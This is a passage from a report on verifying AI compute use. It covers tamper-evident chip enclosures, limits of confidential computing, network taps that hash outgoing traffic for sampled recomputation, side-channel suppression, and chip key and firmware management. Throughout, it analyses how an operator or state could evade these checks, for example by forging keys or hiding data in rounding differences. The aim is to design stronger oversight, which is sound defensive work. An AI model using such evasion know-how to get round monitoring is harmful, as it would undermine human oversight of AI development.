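An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. If the enclosure wall runs between the chip and its cooler, it has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the cooler is inside the wall, air or liquid has to pass through. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling air openings with metal-coated foam, which blocks any straight path to the chip, and using radio waves to sense whether someone has disturbed the foam. For liquid cooling, the coolant could circulate entirely inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside, so that no pipe leads from outside to the chip.

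#### Cables

Any data that leaves the enclosure needs encryption, or an attacker can read or change it on the cable without touching the enclosure. The volume can be large, since an H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips over NVLink. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take the equivalent of about 3% of the chip's computing capacity, and encrypting all traffic to its memory about 11%, which is a good reason to keep the memory inside the enclosure. Special-purpose circuits might do the encryption more efficiently.

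#### Repair

For security, an enclosure should stay sealed, but AI chips fail often. If each of the 466 interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training run had required opening an enclosure, the rate would have been about 20 openings a year for every 100 chips, or 14 for a rack of 72. The true figure is lower, because not every interruption came from faulty hardware, and not every hardware fault requires replacing a chip. Even at a quarter of that rate, a rack sealed for three years would need ten or eleven spare chips.

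Spares work best where every chip connects through central switches, as in Nvidia's NVL72 rack. They work less well in a grid like Google's, where a failed chip also disrupts its neighbours' traffic.

Putting each chip in its own enclosure would make repairs easier, because staff could replace one sealed unit at a time, but engineers would have to adapt the enclosure to every chip model. A rack-sized enclosure can follow a standard shape, so it would be quicker to deploy, though an attacker who broke through it would reach every chip inside. The largest enclosure is the building itself. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that facilities designed to protect AI models from advanced state attackers can be built with proven technology. Such a building would keep thieves out, but it would not stop its owner, who controls access, from tampering with the chips.

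#### False alarms

If each enclosure raises one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 100,000 enclosures would have about 27 a day. Staff would have to check and re-register those chips daily if an alarm erases their keys. If an alarm instead destroys the chip, the operator would lose 10,000 working chips a year, a tenth of the cluster.

Adding sensors can increase false alarms. Petrie and Aarne recommend a network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't get in by disabling just one. But if any of ten sensors can trigger the response, there will be roughly ten times as many false alarms as with one. Requiring two sensors to detect tampering before the response triggers would remove most false alarms, but it would also make the attacker's task easier. Choosing well between these options requires knowing how sensors behave in a hot, vibrating,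 electrically noisy rack.

#### Standby power

An enclosure that monitors its wall for tampering needs power even when the chip is unplugged, or an attacker could disconnect it before breaking in. Petrie and Aarne propose a battery, and O'Gara and colleagues also suggest keeping chips powered during shipment. Designers then have to decide what happens when the battery runs out. If nothing happens, an attacker can wait until the battery is dead and then open the enclosure. If the chip treats a dead battery as an attack, it will erase or destroy itself when left too long in a warehouse.

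### What today's chips protect against

Nvidia's confidential computing is the most relevant protection already in use. It relies on secure boot, remote attestation, an encrypted connection between the AI chip and the main processor (CPU), and a key that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture. Cloud customers can use it to check which software is running and to stop the cloud company's software from reading their data.

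It was not built to resist the chip's owner. Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025 that Nvidia did not claim it was secure against sophisticated physical tampering. According to an earlier RAND report that Ansari quotes, the H100's security features do not protect the chip's own operation from physical attack.

The Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that Nvidia announced at the CES trade show in January 2026, extends the encryption further. According to VentureBeat, it covers every connection among the rack's 72 AI chips and 36 CPUs, including NVLink. Earlier versions protected only single chips or small groups, which is no use for a training run across thousands of chips. Rack-wide encryption would also provide part of the protection intended from the flexHEG enclosure, since data on the cables would already be unreadable. It defends against eavesdropping but does not stop an owner from opening a chip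 and altering a meter, and VentureBeat acknowledges that it would not stop a determined attacker by itself.

In 2025, research including Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* showed that attackers with physical access can defeat the trusted execution environments in current server processors and undermine Nvidia's confidential computing. Intel (2025) replied that its products are still not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix. The security expert Schneier (2025) objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is exactly the threat these protections are supposed to guard against.

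Intel's position is reasonable for ordinary cloud customers, whose provider has cameras, locked cages and a reputation to lose, but in chip governance the provider may be the attacker. KU Leuven (2025) reports that someone with access to a server's motherboard can carry out its researchers' attack without leaving any trace for an inspector to find. Trusted execution environments alone are therefore neither tamper-resistant nor tamper-evident against an owner. Sealing the whole motherboard inside an enclosure that shows damage would help, because an attacker would have to get through the enclosure first.

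Even if nobody has tampered with the chip, attestation doesn't cover everything a verifier needs to know. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains that an attestation report describes only one protected workload, so the operator could run a second one on the same machine without any monitoring. She roughly calculates that an operator who hid 1% of the work of 10,000 chips this way could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 100 days.

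A report can also leave out settings that change how the software behaves. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's private AI system, it stressed that such omissions create weaknesses. Gloria Z thinks they may be the most likely way for this kind of protection to fail. Fixing them requires careful software work but no new hardware.

### Resistance or evidence?

O'Gara and colleagues say the hardware may have to withstand tampering even by states. They argue that hardware mechanisms are most valuable where nobody can rely on courts or goodwill, for example between rival governments. Secretly evading an agreement could bring large economic or military advantages, so an attacker would be willing to spend a lot.

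Ansari would settle for the kind of evidence of tampering that nuclear inspectors rely on, because he thinks altering thousands of chips one by one would be too expensive even for a state. Petrie and Aarne think such evidence is enough for checking what a chip has done, but they want the hardware to respond to tampering when it must limit what the chip can do in future.

#### One broken chip

In a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with its own private key, an operator who opens one chip and copies its key can sign false readings for that chip. This gains the operator almost nothing, because hiding a training run of 10^25 FLOP within a month would require doing the same to about 10,000 chips.

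Random inspections are very likely to catch tampering on that scale. If 10% of the chips show damage, an inspector who examines 50 at random has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one damaged chip. If the operator tampers with only 100 chips, the inspector would need to examine about 3,000 for a 95% chance. But 100 chips working at 40% of their peak speed would take nearly eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

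Tamper evidence works well here, and Ansari is right that a verifier does not need to stop every attack. His claim that altering thousands of chips is too expensive is less certain, because nobody has published a cost per chip. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. Reworking a circuit board is much easier than altering the inside of a chip, but the reports show that people will modify hardware on an industrial scale when AI chips are scarce enough.

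Inspectors also have to arrive before the training run ends. The 10^26 FLOP run described earlier takes 29 days, so a team that visits every three months could find the damage two months after the model was finished. Inspectors could then use the evidence to justify a penalty, but they couldn't get the model back. Gloria Z argues that AI is harder to govern than nuclear weapons partly because a model is just a collection of numbers, which anyone can copy or carry across a border.

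#### A secret that all chips share

Suppose one secret, such as the firmware key in a badly designed PUF enclosure, protects all 100,000 chips. The operator can take one chip to a laboratory, extract the secret, report the chip as lost, and use the secret on the others. Inspectors could examine every remaining chip and find no damage.

The secret an attacker needs may also be stored outside the chips. Gloria Z notes that verifiers trust a chip's reports because the manufacturer has certified the chip's key. Anyone who can use the manufacturer's certifying key can therefore produce valid reports for chips they have never touched, or that don't exist. She considers this the hardest part of the technology to accept. More tamper-resistant chips can't prevent this kind of forgery, so key management has to address it.

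| Attack | What the attacker gains | Would a stronger chip help? | Would tamper evidence help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a chip that has its own key | False readings from that chip | Yes, by raising the cost per chip | Yes, if the attacker needs many chips |
| Opening a chip that holds a shared secret | Power over every chip | Yes, but it would have to withstand a state | Hardly, since only one chip is damaged |
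| Copying the manufacturer's certifying key | False reports from any chip, real or invented | No | No, since nobody opened a chip |
| Stealing a model's weights from one chip | The whole model | Yes | Only after the theft |

The comparison suggests settling how the chips' keys are designed before setting a standard for tamper resistance. If each chip has its own key and nothing in one chip unlocks another, tamper evidence with frequent inspections is enough against an operator who cheats in secret. If chips share a secret, each one needs protection that probably doesn't exist yet.

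Separate keys don't fully remove the danger, because all chips of one model share a design. An attacker who takes one apart may find a firmware flaw that they can exploit on the rest without opening them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the design from chip to chip, for example by making some parts rewirable, so that one discovery affects only a fraction of the chips. This would complicate manufacturing and auditing.

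Two uses still call for tamper resistance. One is protecting model weights, because a thief needs to break only one chip. The other is enforcing a compute cap or licence after a state openly abandons an agreement, because evidence of tampering would not deter such a state.

### What would show that hardware is secure enough?

Petrie and Aarne propose that cheating should cost more than it is worth for most actors in most circumstances. To apply this test, a verifier needs some evidence of what an attack would cost.

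#### Certification

An independent laboratory can test a device against a written standard. The best known for secure hardware is FIPS 140, a US government standard that sets four security levels for cryptographic devices. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale at the top level in 2025, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though somebody had broken an older IBM device.

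These devices show that tamper-responding enclosures can be commercial products. They are weaker evidence that the same can be done for AI chips, which are far harder to enclose. O'Gara and colleagues suggest extending the two highest levels to cover high-performance chips and side-channel attacks.

Some relevant standards already exist. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for shielded rack enclosures and for AI chips that protect a model even under physical attack. But its purpose is to protect models from theft, so the operator wants the protections to work. A governance standard would have to include tests in which the operator is the attacker. Any certificate shows only that a device withstood the tests in the standard, and attackers may have better methods a few years later.

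#### The cost of an attack

An attacker has to learn how to defeat a device only once, but has to repeat the attack on every device they want to open. The difficulty of repeating it determines whether the attack can be used on thousands of chips. Petrie and Aarne say that this difficulty depends on how often an attempt succeeds, how much equipment is available, and how much time and money each attempt takes.

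Suppose a team needs one day to open an enclosure without triggering its tamper response, and succeeds four times out of five. To get 10,000 usable chips, the operator must open 12,500 enclosures and lose 2,500 chips. Twenty teams would need 625 days, more than half of a chip's three-year service life. If practice cuts each attempt to one hour, the same teams could finish in 78 working days. A pass or fail certificate would not show this difference, because the enclosure is the same in both cases.

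These figures are invented because nobody has published real ones for an AI chip. An expert could guess them from the design, but the guess might easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which is enough to change the answer.

#### Red-team trials

Figures for tamper resistance have to come from people who try to break the device. A successful attack sets an upper limit on the time and resources an attacker would need, but a failed one shows only that the team could not do it with the time and equipment it had. A useful report would therefore include the hours worked, the equipment used, the number of devices ruined, and whether the tenth enclosure took less time to break into than the first.

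Trials of tamper evidence are easier to interpret. A red team could open some enclosures, reseal them and mix them with untouched ones. Inspectors would then try to identify the opened ones without knowing which they were. If they recognise only half of the opened enclosures, and the operator has opened 10% of the cluster, examining 100 at random gives them a 99.4% chance of catching at least one. A state may be better at resealing than the red team, so the trial probably overstates the share inspectors would recognise, but with a sample that large they could recognise far fewer and still probably catch one.

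Trials would be more convincing if anyone could take part. Makers of secure hardware tend to keep their methods secret, and Petrie and Aarne found little public information about how the IBM and Private Machines devices work. Secrecy slows attackers down, but a rival state has no reason to trust a device it can't examine. An open design such as flexHEG lets attackers study it early, but also lets outsiders find flaws before anyone installs 100,000 copies. Open trials won't show what intelligence agencies can do. Petrie and Aarne suggest that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security may be better able to judge whether an enclosure could stop a state.

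### Something to attack

Published work on enclosures for AI servers still consists mostly of designs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists a tamper-proof enclosure by Happel (2026) among proposed solutions, but there is no public record that anyone has built it. In April 2026, Ansari counted flexHEG among the designs that lack a working prototype.

A talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) described experiments in using commercially available products to destroy a GPU on command, a response that a tamper sensor could trigger. The experiments covered only that response, not the sensor or the enclosure.

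Some useful work needs no new hardware. Designers can go through a proposal and remove every secret that chips share. This should happen before anyone builds an enclosure, because a strong enclosure around a shared secret would be a waste of money. Data centre operators could publish how often staff need to open a server and why, which would show whether a sealed rack is practical. Statisticians can work out how many chips to inspect and how often.

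Somebody has to build an enclosure and let others attack it, because analysis can't establish the cost per chip, the false alarm rate or how often inspectors notice that an enclosure has been opened. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to AI chips would take 2 to 10 person-years, including choosing the seals, planning for maintenance and ideally testing with a red team. They expect results that operators could use within one to three years.

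The first enclosures could be tested with electric heaters inside instead of AI chips. A heater can give off 1,200 watts, as a B200 does, at a tiny fraction of the price. Engineers could leave dozens of these boxes running in a working data centre for months to count false alarms, then hand them to a red team to break open. Only enclosures that passed these tests would need the more expensive tests with real chips, which would check the data connections and whether the tamper response destroys what it is supposed to.

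## Can monitoring around the chips replace trust in the chips?

Monitoring can replace much of the trust in the chips if the building is guarded and a recording device sits on every cable that leaves it. The operator could then use any chips with any firmware, because the verifier would rely on a record of the data going in and out and would rerun a sample of the work. Most of the difficulty would move from the chips to the cables, the building and a small checking facility. The most detailed design of this kind was still conceptual in April 2026.

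### What a tap records

A network tap is a device on a data cable that copies or fingerprints the traffic passing through it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. The chips in a cluster exchange far more data with each other than with the outside world. When a model answers customers, each token typically travels with about 200 bytes of overhead data. If 100,000 chips each write 2,000 tokens a second, the cluster sends out about 40 gigabytes a second, less than a twentieth of what a single H100 can exchange with neighbouring chips over NVLink.

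The operator has to keep a copy of all this traffic. At that rate, storing a year of it would take 1,260 petabytes, or about €22.5 million of hard drives. Cankaya and colleagues put this below 1% of the cost of such a data centre, and compression would greatly reduce it.

The verifier must not read the traffic, because it contains customers' questions and the company's secrets. The tap therefore sends only a hash, a short fingerprint of the data. The common hash function SHA-256 turns a text of any length into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. No one knows a practical way to recover the text from its hash, or to find a second text with the same hash. Once the verifier has the hash, the operator can keep the text private for now but can't later pass off a different text as the original.

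A verifier could still guess short pieces of text from their hashes. Language models choose each token from a list of about 200,000, so the verifier could hash the whole list and recognise any token that was hashed on its own. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could work out a meaningful phrase of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend sending at least ten tokens in each message, or computing each hash over many packets.

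### From the cable to the check

The design works as follows:

1. The operator's device and the verifier's device each commit to a random number, then reveal it. The system combines the two, so neither side can choose the result.
2. A device called an active warden uses these shared numbers to overwrite the parts of each packet's header that a sender could choose freely. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule. Otherwise, the operator could hide messages in the headers or the timing.
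3. The tap hashes the contents of a fixed number of packets and sends the hash to the verifier through an optical fibre.
4. A splitter, a simple glass part that divides the light, gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends. The operator computes the same hashes and confirms that the tap has sent nothing else.
5. The operator stores the traffic, with an index showing which jobs each hash covers.
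6. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator gives the matching data to a checking facility.
7. The facility confirms that the data matches the hashes, runs the jobs again and compares the results.

Suppose each packet carries one token and each hash covers 150 packets. The model writes a 120-token answer, then a 70-token answer. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash covers the remaining 40 and the 110 tokens that follow. If the verifier challenges the first hash, the operator supplies both questions and both answers. The facility gives the questions to the declared model, rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them. If a different model wrote the answers, the new text will differ and the hashes won't match.

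The two sides have to agree on how many packets each hash covers. If every packet has its own hash, the verifier might need to store up to 200 petabytes of hashes a year. If one hash covers a whole month, the facility would have to repeat a month's work to check it.

The splitters are the most useful part of the design because they let each side check the other's equipment without having to trust it. The operator needs to know only that the output of the verifier's tap is correct, not how the tap works inside. Both sides can inspect a splitter under a microscope, which is impossible in practice for a modern chip with billions of transistors.

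### Why 300 checks are enough

Random sampling makes recomputation practical. If an operator misreports a share *p* of its jobs, the chance that *n* random checks include at least one misreported job is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1%, a single check has a 1% chance of catching the operator, and 300 checks have a 95.1% chance.

| Random checks | Chance of catching 1% misreported | Chance of catching 0.1% misreported |
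|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

The total number of jobs doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 checks work as well for a billion jobs as for a million. One percent is also a sensible target because, in a cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, 1% of the computing power would need about 290 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, which leaves time for many rounds of checks. But jobs differ in size, and a single misreported training run could use a large fraction of the compute even if it is a tiny fraction of the jobs. The verifier should therefore sample by computing time rather than by number of jobs.

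The same formula applies to false alarms. If harmless faults cause a mismatch in one check in 1,000, an honest operator has a 26% chance of at least one mismatch in 300 checks. A mismatch alone doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a software bug or a stray particle that flipped a bit, so the two sides would need an agreed way to investigate.

A more serious limit is that sampling covers only traffic that crossed a tap. If someone secretly trains a model and keeps it inside the building, the verifier has nothing to sample. Cankaya and colleagues say that taps at the boundary stop the results of hidden work from leaving but don't directly stop the work. They argue that after enough successful checks, the declared jobs would account for all of the cluster's time. That is convincing for a cluster that is always busy, but if customers use only half of its capacity, the verifier also needs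 evidence that the other half was idle.

### Running the same job twice

Recomputation works best if the second run gives exactly the same result as the first. AI chips round their results, and the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. The order can change with the type of chip, the software and the number of requests the chip handles together. A tiny rounding difference occasionally changes which token the model outputs.

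If the checkers tolerate such differences, the operator can hide a message in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from earlier research that about 0.1 bits per token could pass unnoticed. At that rate, 200,000 chips each writing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which the cluster runs at full capacity and the operator controls every answer. The other channels they expect to remain are far smaller. Faked hardware failures, for example, could carry only about one kilobit a day.

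The remedy is to make the computation exactly repeatable. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* argues that the operator only needs to record the model's weights, the type of chip, the software versions, how the work was spread across chips, and how many requests each chip handled together. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment. Other hardware could use this record to reproduce the original rounding. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a 4-billion-parameter model, with an emulator that is not yet efficient. The Chinese company DeepSeek has also published software that gives identical results regardless of how many requests are handled together, reportedly with little loss of speed.

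Exact repetition therefore looks achievable for a model's answers, but a data centre also sends out other data, such as file transfers, engineers' remote sessions and readings from cooling fans. Nobody can check a fan's speed by recomputing it, so the rules would have to limit how much unverifiable data like this the operator may send. Cankaya asks other engineers how much of its outgoing traffic a working data centre could account for in practice.

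### Which cables need a tap

Network taps at the edge of a data centre are cheap. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that about 150 mid-range FPGAs (rewirable chips) and 300 optical transceivers could cover a data centre with 200,000 AI chips, even if its traffic were 100 times the volume of the answers sent to customers. The parts would cost about $885,000, or roughly 0.01% of the data centre's price.

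Taps inside the data centre would reveal more than monitoring at its edge, including the exchanges between chips during training. They would also be a backup if the operator evaded the monitoring at the edge. But internal traffic is so heavy that taps could only sample it. Sampling the links between chips would add an estimated 0.2% to 1.5% to the data centre's cost.

A splitter also can't tap some of those links, because it works on optical fibre and the chips in an Nvidia NVL72 rack communicate through copper. Cankaya expects that copper taps would need help from the makers of switches or signal repeaters, and at least a year of development before anyone could manufacture them. Google connects more than 9,000 of its chips in a single group, so a whole frontier training run could take place inside one group without any data crossing a tap between groups. As these tightly connected groups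 grow, the verifier will depend more on the taps at the edge.

### A checking facility that neither side controls

The tap design leaves open how to build the checking facility. Cankaya's system overview, a working paper published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a facility for rival states. It is inside the operator's data centre, so confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. It contains three small clusters, connected to the outside only by a few controlled links. The operator trusts one cluster, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last. The clusters come from different suppliers, so a single back door can't affect all of them.

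All three clusters receive the same data and do the same check, and a result leaves the facility only if they agree. The verifier would normally learn only which hashes passed. There are three ways for a check to fail:

- If the operator can't produce data that matches the hash, it fails outright.
- If the data matches the hash but the recomputed result is different, the two sides investigate.
- If the three clusters disagree, no result leaves the facility, and the disagreement itself leads to an investigation.

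Recomputing AI work needs fast AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to trust fully. Each cluster therefore pairs these chips with a much simpler trusted computer. The trusted computer gives the AI chips the question but not the operator's claimed answer, then compares the two answers itself. A corrupted AI chip can't fake a match because it never receives the claimed answer.

Cankaya advises against trying to build one complex chip that both sides trust. Researchers in nuclear arms control have worked on mutually trusted electronics for three decades and, by his account, have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. This is a strong argument for using three distrusted machines instead of one trusted machine, though the approach relies on the three sharing no weakness.

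The facility also puts the operator at risk because it holds model weights and customers' data beside programmable machines that the verifier supplied. Even a leak of a few bits could matter, and a deliberate error could leak one bit by causing a check to fail. The two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. The facility might fill only three racks, so guards could watch it far more closely than a whole data centre.

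Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that they ran a computation correctly without revealing the data, could eventually make the facility unnecessary. One published method took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 300 proofs would take 67 chip-hours, a small amount of computing for a company with thousands of chips. However, current methods work with whole numbers and don't reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a second option until they improve.

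The system can also include timed memory tests, similar to the memory puzzle that Monfared and colleagues tried, to check whether chips reported as idle really are. Filling a machine's memory with random data also erases any half-trained model left there. Clearing the working memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and clearing their disks would take hours.

### Stopping data from going round the taps

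Taps are of little use if the operator can get data out another way. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys the possible routes, which include radio waves, sound, power cables, cooling water and hidden optical fibres. It proposes limiting the total leakage to a few kilobits a second rather than blocking the routes completely. At 5 kilobits a second, smuggling out a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years, even at one byte per parameter.

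The defences use a basic limit on communication. The greatest possible data rate *C* of a channel is *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*), where *B* is the width of the frequency band, *S* is the strength of the signal and *N* is the strength of the noise. The verifier can lower *S* with metal enclosures, filters on power cables, and gaps between objects that would otherwise carry sound. It can raise *N* by adding noise. Inspectors look for hidden transmitters, and sensors check for unexpected signals, which forces a cheater to transmit faintly. The verifier can hold a radio band one gigahertz wide to one kilobit a second only by keeping the signal below a millionth of the noise.

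MIRI estimates that the parts for monitoring a group of eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. Guards and inspections would cost extra. Searching ten racks for hidden devices would mean disassembling or destroying hardware worth tens of millions of dollars. MIRI's survey is based on three weeks of research, and MIRI expects the parties to an agreement to build and attack a prototype before they rely on the design.

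A limit of a few kilobits a second works well against stealing model weights and against training one model across several sites. It does less to stop an operator that wants only a hidden model's answers. At 5 kilobits a second, the operator could send out 54 megabytes a day, or about nine million words of text. Sending instructions to the model would be easier still, because the tap design doesn't restrict hidden messages in incoming data, and a customer's question can contain anything. The verifier would therefore need the memory tests, or taps inside the building, to rule out a secretly running model.

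### Attestation for a whole data centre

In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (2025), Onni Aarne, who co-wrote the flexHEG reports, proposes a different way to extend checks to the whole building. He starts from remote attestation, the signed statements that individual processors, AI chips and network chips can already produce about themselves, and would combine these into one system that covers the entire site. Tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can view, and verifiable controls on who enters, would protect the equipment. The operator could then prove that a certain model was running with certain safeguards, without revealing the model's weights.

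This design still relies on trust in the chips but adds evidence that nobody has tampered with them. This evidence is useful because the recent attacks on trusted execution environments required physical access to the server, which cameras and entry records would make hard to conceal. The design also has commercial appeal, since customers already pay for some of these features. According to Aarne, it still needs protocol research and precise standards that a law or agreement could cite.

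Aarne hopes that states could eventually use such proofs with one another. Cankaya doubts that rival governments would rely on them, because they would have to believe that a chipmaker could resist its own government. Attestation across a whole site therefore better suits a regulator that already trusts the chipmaker, while taps better suit states that trust neither the chipmaker nor each other.

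### What happens to the four questions

| Question | Taps and recomputation | Attestation for the whole site |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Disappears for declared jobs, because the checkers run them again; remains for work whose results stay inside | Shrinks, because the chips report what software they run |
| Metering | Shrinks: the verifier can calculate compute from the declared jobs, but must also account for idle time | Remains, unless the attested software keeps the count |
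| Tamper resistance | Moves to the taps, the checking facility and the building | Remains, though cameras make an attack riskier |
| Keys and updates | Shrinks to the taps' signing keys and the checking software | Remains in full, because each proof depends on the manufacturers' keys |

The taps would also have to resist tampering, since somebody could replace one, cut its power or copy the key it uses to sign hashes. But guarding 150 taps is much easier than guarding 200,000 AI chips, and a tap with its logic fixed in hardware has no software to update. The checking facility does run software, which has to change whenever the rules change, so both sides would have to approve each new program.

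People whom the operator doesn't control need to watch the building itself. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of who enters and which machines they touch, along with random inspections of the cables, splitters and sensors. MIRI suggests multinational guards and inspection teams whose members watch one another. A company under domestic regulation might accept an occasional inspector, but permanent foreign guards inside a country's most valuable data centres would need a treaty.

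These designs also apply only to sites the operator has declared. Taps on one data centre can't detect a second one elsewhere, and Cankaya and colleagues leave the search for undeclared chips to other methods.

### One server, one tap and one checker

Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device, and that the parts would cost less than the engineers' time. The device could consist of one server running a model, a tap built on an FPGA and a second server to repeat the work. Their Python simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much.

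Most of the parts exist separately. The Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 FPGA-based devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, and researchers at Rice University have built an active warden from a programmable network switch. As of Cankaya's 2026 overview, nobody had hardwired an active warden into an FPGA, and he described the first prototype of the whole system as a future step. The engineering company Amodo Design has begun work on taps and memory tests.

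The estimate of a few months comes from the designers. Cankaya also wrote or co-wrote the tap paper, the cost estimates, the system overview and the survey of hidden channels, so agreement among these sources is not independent confirmation. The estimate is plausible for a demonstration with one server, because the tap's tasks are simple and similar devices are on sale. The estimate doesn't cover the guarded building or the three-cluster checking facility.

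Building the demonstration is the best next step, since it is cheap and would test the paper's assumptions. Engineers could find out whether the warden disrupts ordinary connections, whether the hashes still match after weeks of normal use, and how often checks fail when no one is cheating. A red team could then run an undeclared job on the server and try to get the result past the tap. The defences against other hidden channels need a separate prototype, which could be built with a single group of racks.

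Alongside the demonstration, researchers should test the cost estimates' assumption about how much traffic, and of what kind, crosses the edge of a real data centre. Operators could help by measuring this traffic and publishing totals without revealing any content. Researchers also need to work out what an operator could achieve with a few kilobits a second. If nine million words a day from a hidden model would make cheating worthwhile, taps at the edge can't be the only safeguard, even if the demonstration works well.

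## Who would hold the keys and approve updates?

In the most detailed proposals, several states would each hold a signing key, and a chip would accept new firmware only if enough of them had signed it. Existing chips contain many of the parts this needs. The political side is less developed. Ansari notes that people have proposed sharing the power to disable chips among several jurisdictions, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

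### What a signature proves

Firmware signatures work like the signatures on a chip's readings. The signer's software combines the file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. The check fails if even one character of the file changes, and nobody knows a practical way to produce a valid signature without the private key. A valid signature doesn't show whether the rightful holder or a thief used the key, or whether the file does what the signers think it does.

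A verifier also has to know whose key it is. The manufacturer therefore signs a certificate, a short file stating that a certain public key belongs to a certain chip. A full governance scheme would involve four kinds of private key:

| Private key | Likely holder | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip's identity key | The chip itself | Sign false readings for that chip |
| Certifying key | The manufacturer | Sign reports from chips that don't exist |
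| Firmware-signing key | The manufacturer or a group of approvers | Replace the meter or the rule on every chip |
| Licence key | A regulator or a group of states | Issue unlimited licences |

### A chip's key, from factory to scrapyard

Two open-source roots of trust show how companies manage such keys today. Caliptra, published by CHIPS Alliance (2024), is a block that chipmakers build into data-centre processors. Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips. OpenTitan is a design for a separate security chip, which already ships in Chromebooks.

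Each Caliptra chip has its own random secret. At startup, the chip combines this secret with a hash of its firmware to derive signing keys. Changing the firmware changes the keys, so altered firmware can't sign reports as the original.

The chip gets its identity in the factory. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, a test machine sets the chip's fuses, including hashes of the keys that may sign its firmware. The chip then requests a certificate, and a hardware security module (a protected computer that stores keys) checks the request and endorses the chip's identity. A dishonest factory could copy the chip's secret at this point, or obtain certificates for chips that don't exist. CHIPS Alliance lists malicious manufacturing as a threat but leaves the factory's operational security outside its specification.

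The British chipmaker Graphcore designed its AI chips so that even the manufacturer never learns the root secret. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) explains that an update to the chip's start-up software changes one of the keys derived from that secret, and that Graphcore can't calculate the new key to certify it. Each chip therefore needs a new certificate after such an update. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, that would give a cheater 100,000 opportunities to slip in a false key.

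A chip in service signs its attestation reports, and the verifier follows the certificates back to the manufacturer. If a chip's key leaks, the manufacturer can add the key's certificate to a public revocation list. Withdrawing a firmware-signing key is harder because each chip has to reject that key from then on. Caliptra does this with fuses, but CHIPS Alliance sets aside only four bits for revoking one common type of manufacturer key. If each bit retires one key, changing keys every year would use up the bits in four years.

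When a chip is retired, somebody has to revoke its certificate and confirm that the chip no longer works. Otherwise, an operator could report it as scrapped and secretly keep using it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the flexHEG study, suggests denying operating licences to missing chips, which would reassure other states if the chips really were lost.

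### How an update reaches the chip

1. Programmers write the new firmware and publish its source code.
2. Reviewers read the code, convert it into the form the chip runs, and confirm that the result matches the file awaiting signature. Gloria Z points out that this needs a fully repeatable conversion process, which most software still lacks.
3. The approvers sign the file's hash.
4. The chip's permanent start-up code computes the same hash and checks the signatures. Caliptra is designed to check one from the manufacturer and one from the owner.
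5. The chip compares the firmware's security version number with the lowest number it may accept, and refuses anything older.
6. Once the new version works, the chip raises that minimum.

The last two steps are necessary because old firmware keeps its genuine signature forever. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, warns that a single flawed release can remain exploitable indefinitely on any chip whose minimum firmware version nobody has raised. He recommends that chips include this minimum in their attestation reports. Caliptra has a fuse that turns off these version checks, so a verifier would need to know that the fuse had not been set.

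Caliptra reserves 128 bits for the version number. If the chip burns one fuse for each increase, it can record 128 increases, enough for monthly updates for more than ten years. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025), who originated the concept, proposes updating rules as often as every ten minutes so that governments can respond to an AI emergency. At that rate, 128 fuses would last about 21 hours. Rules that change this quickly would therefore need their own version numbers, kept in secure memory that the chip can rewrite.

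### Why the firmware can't stay fixed

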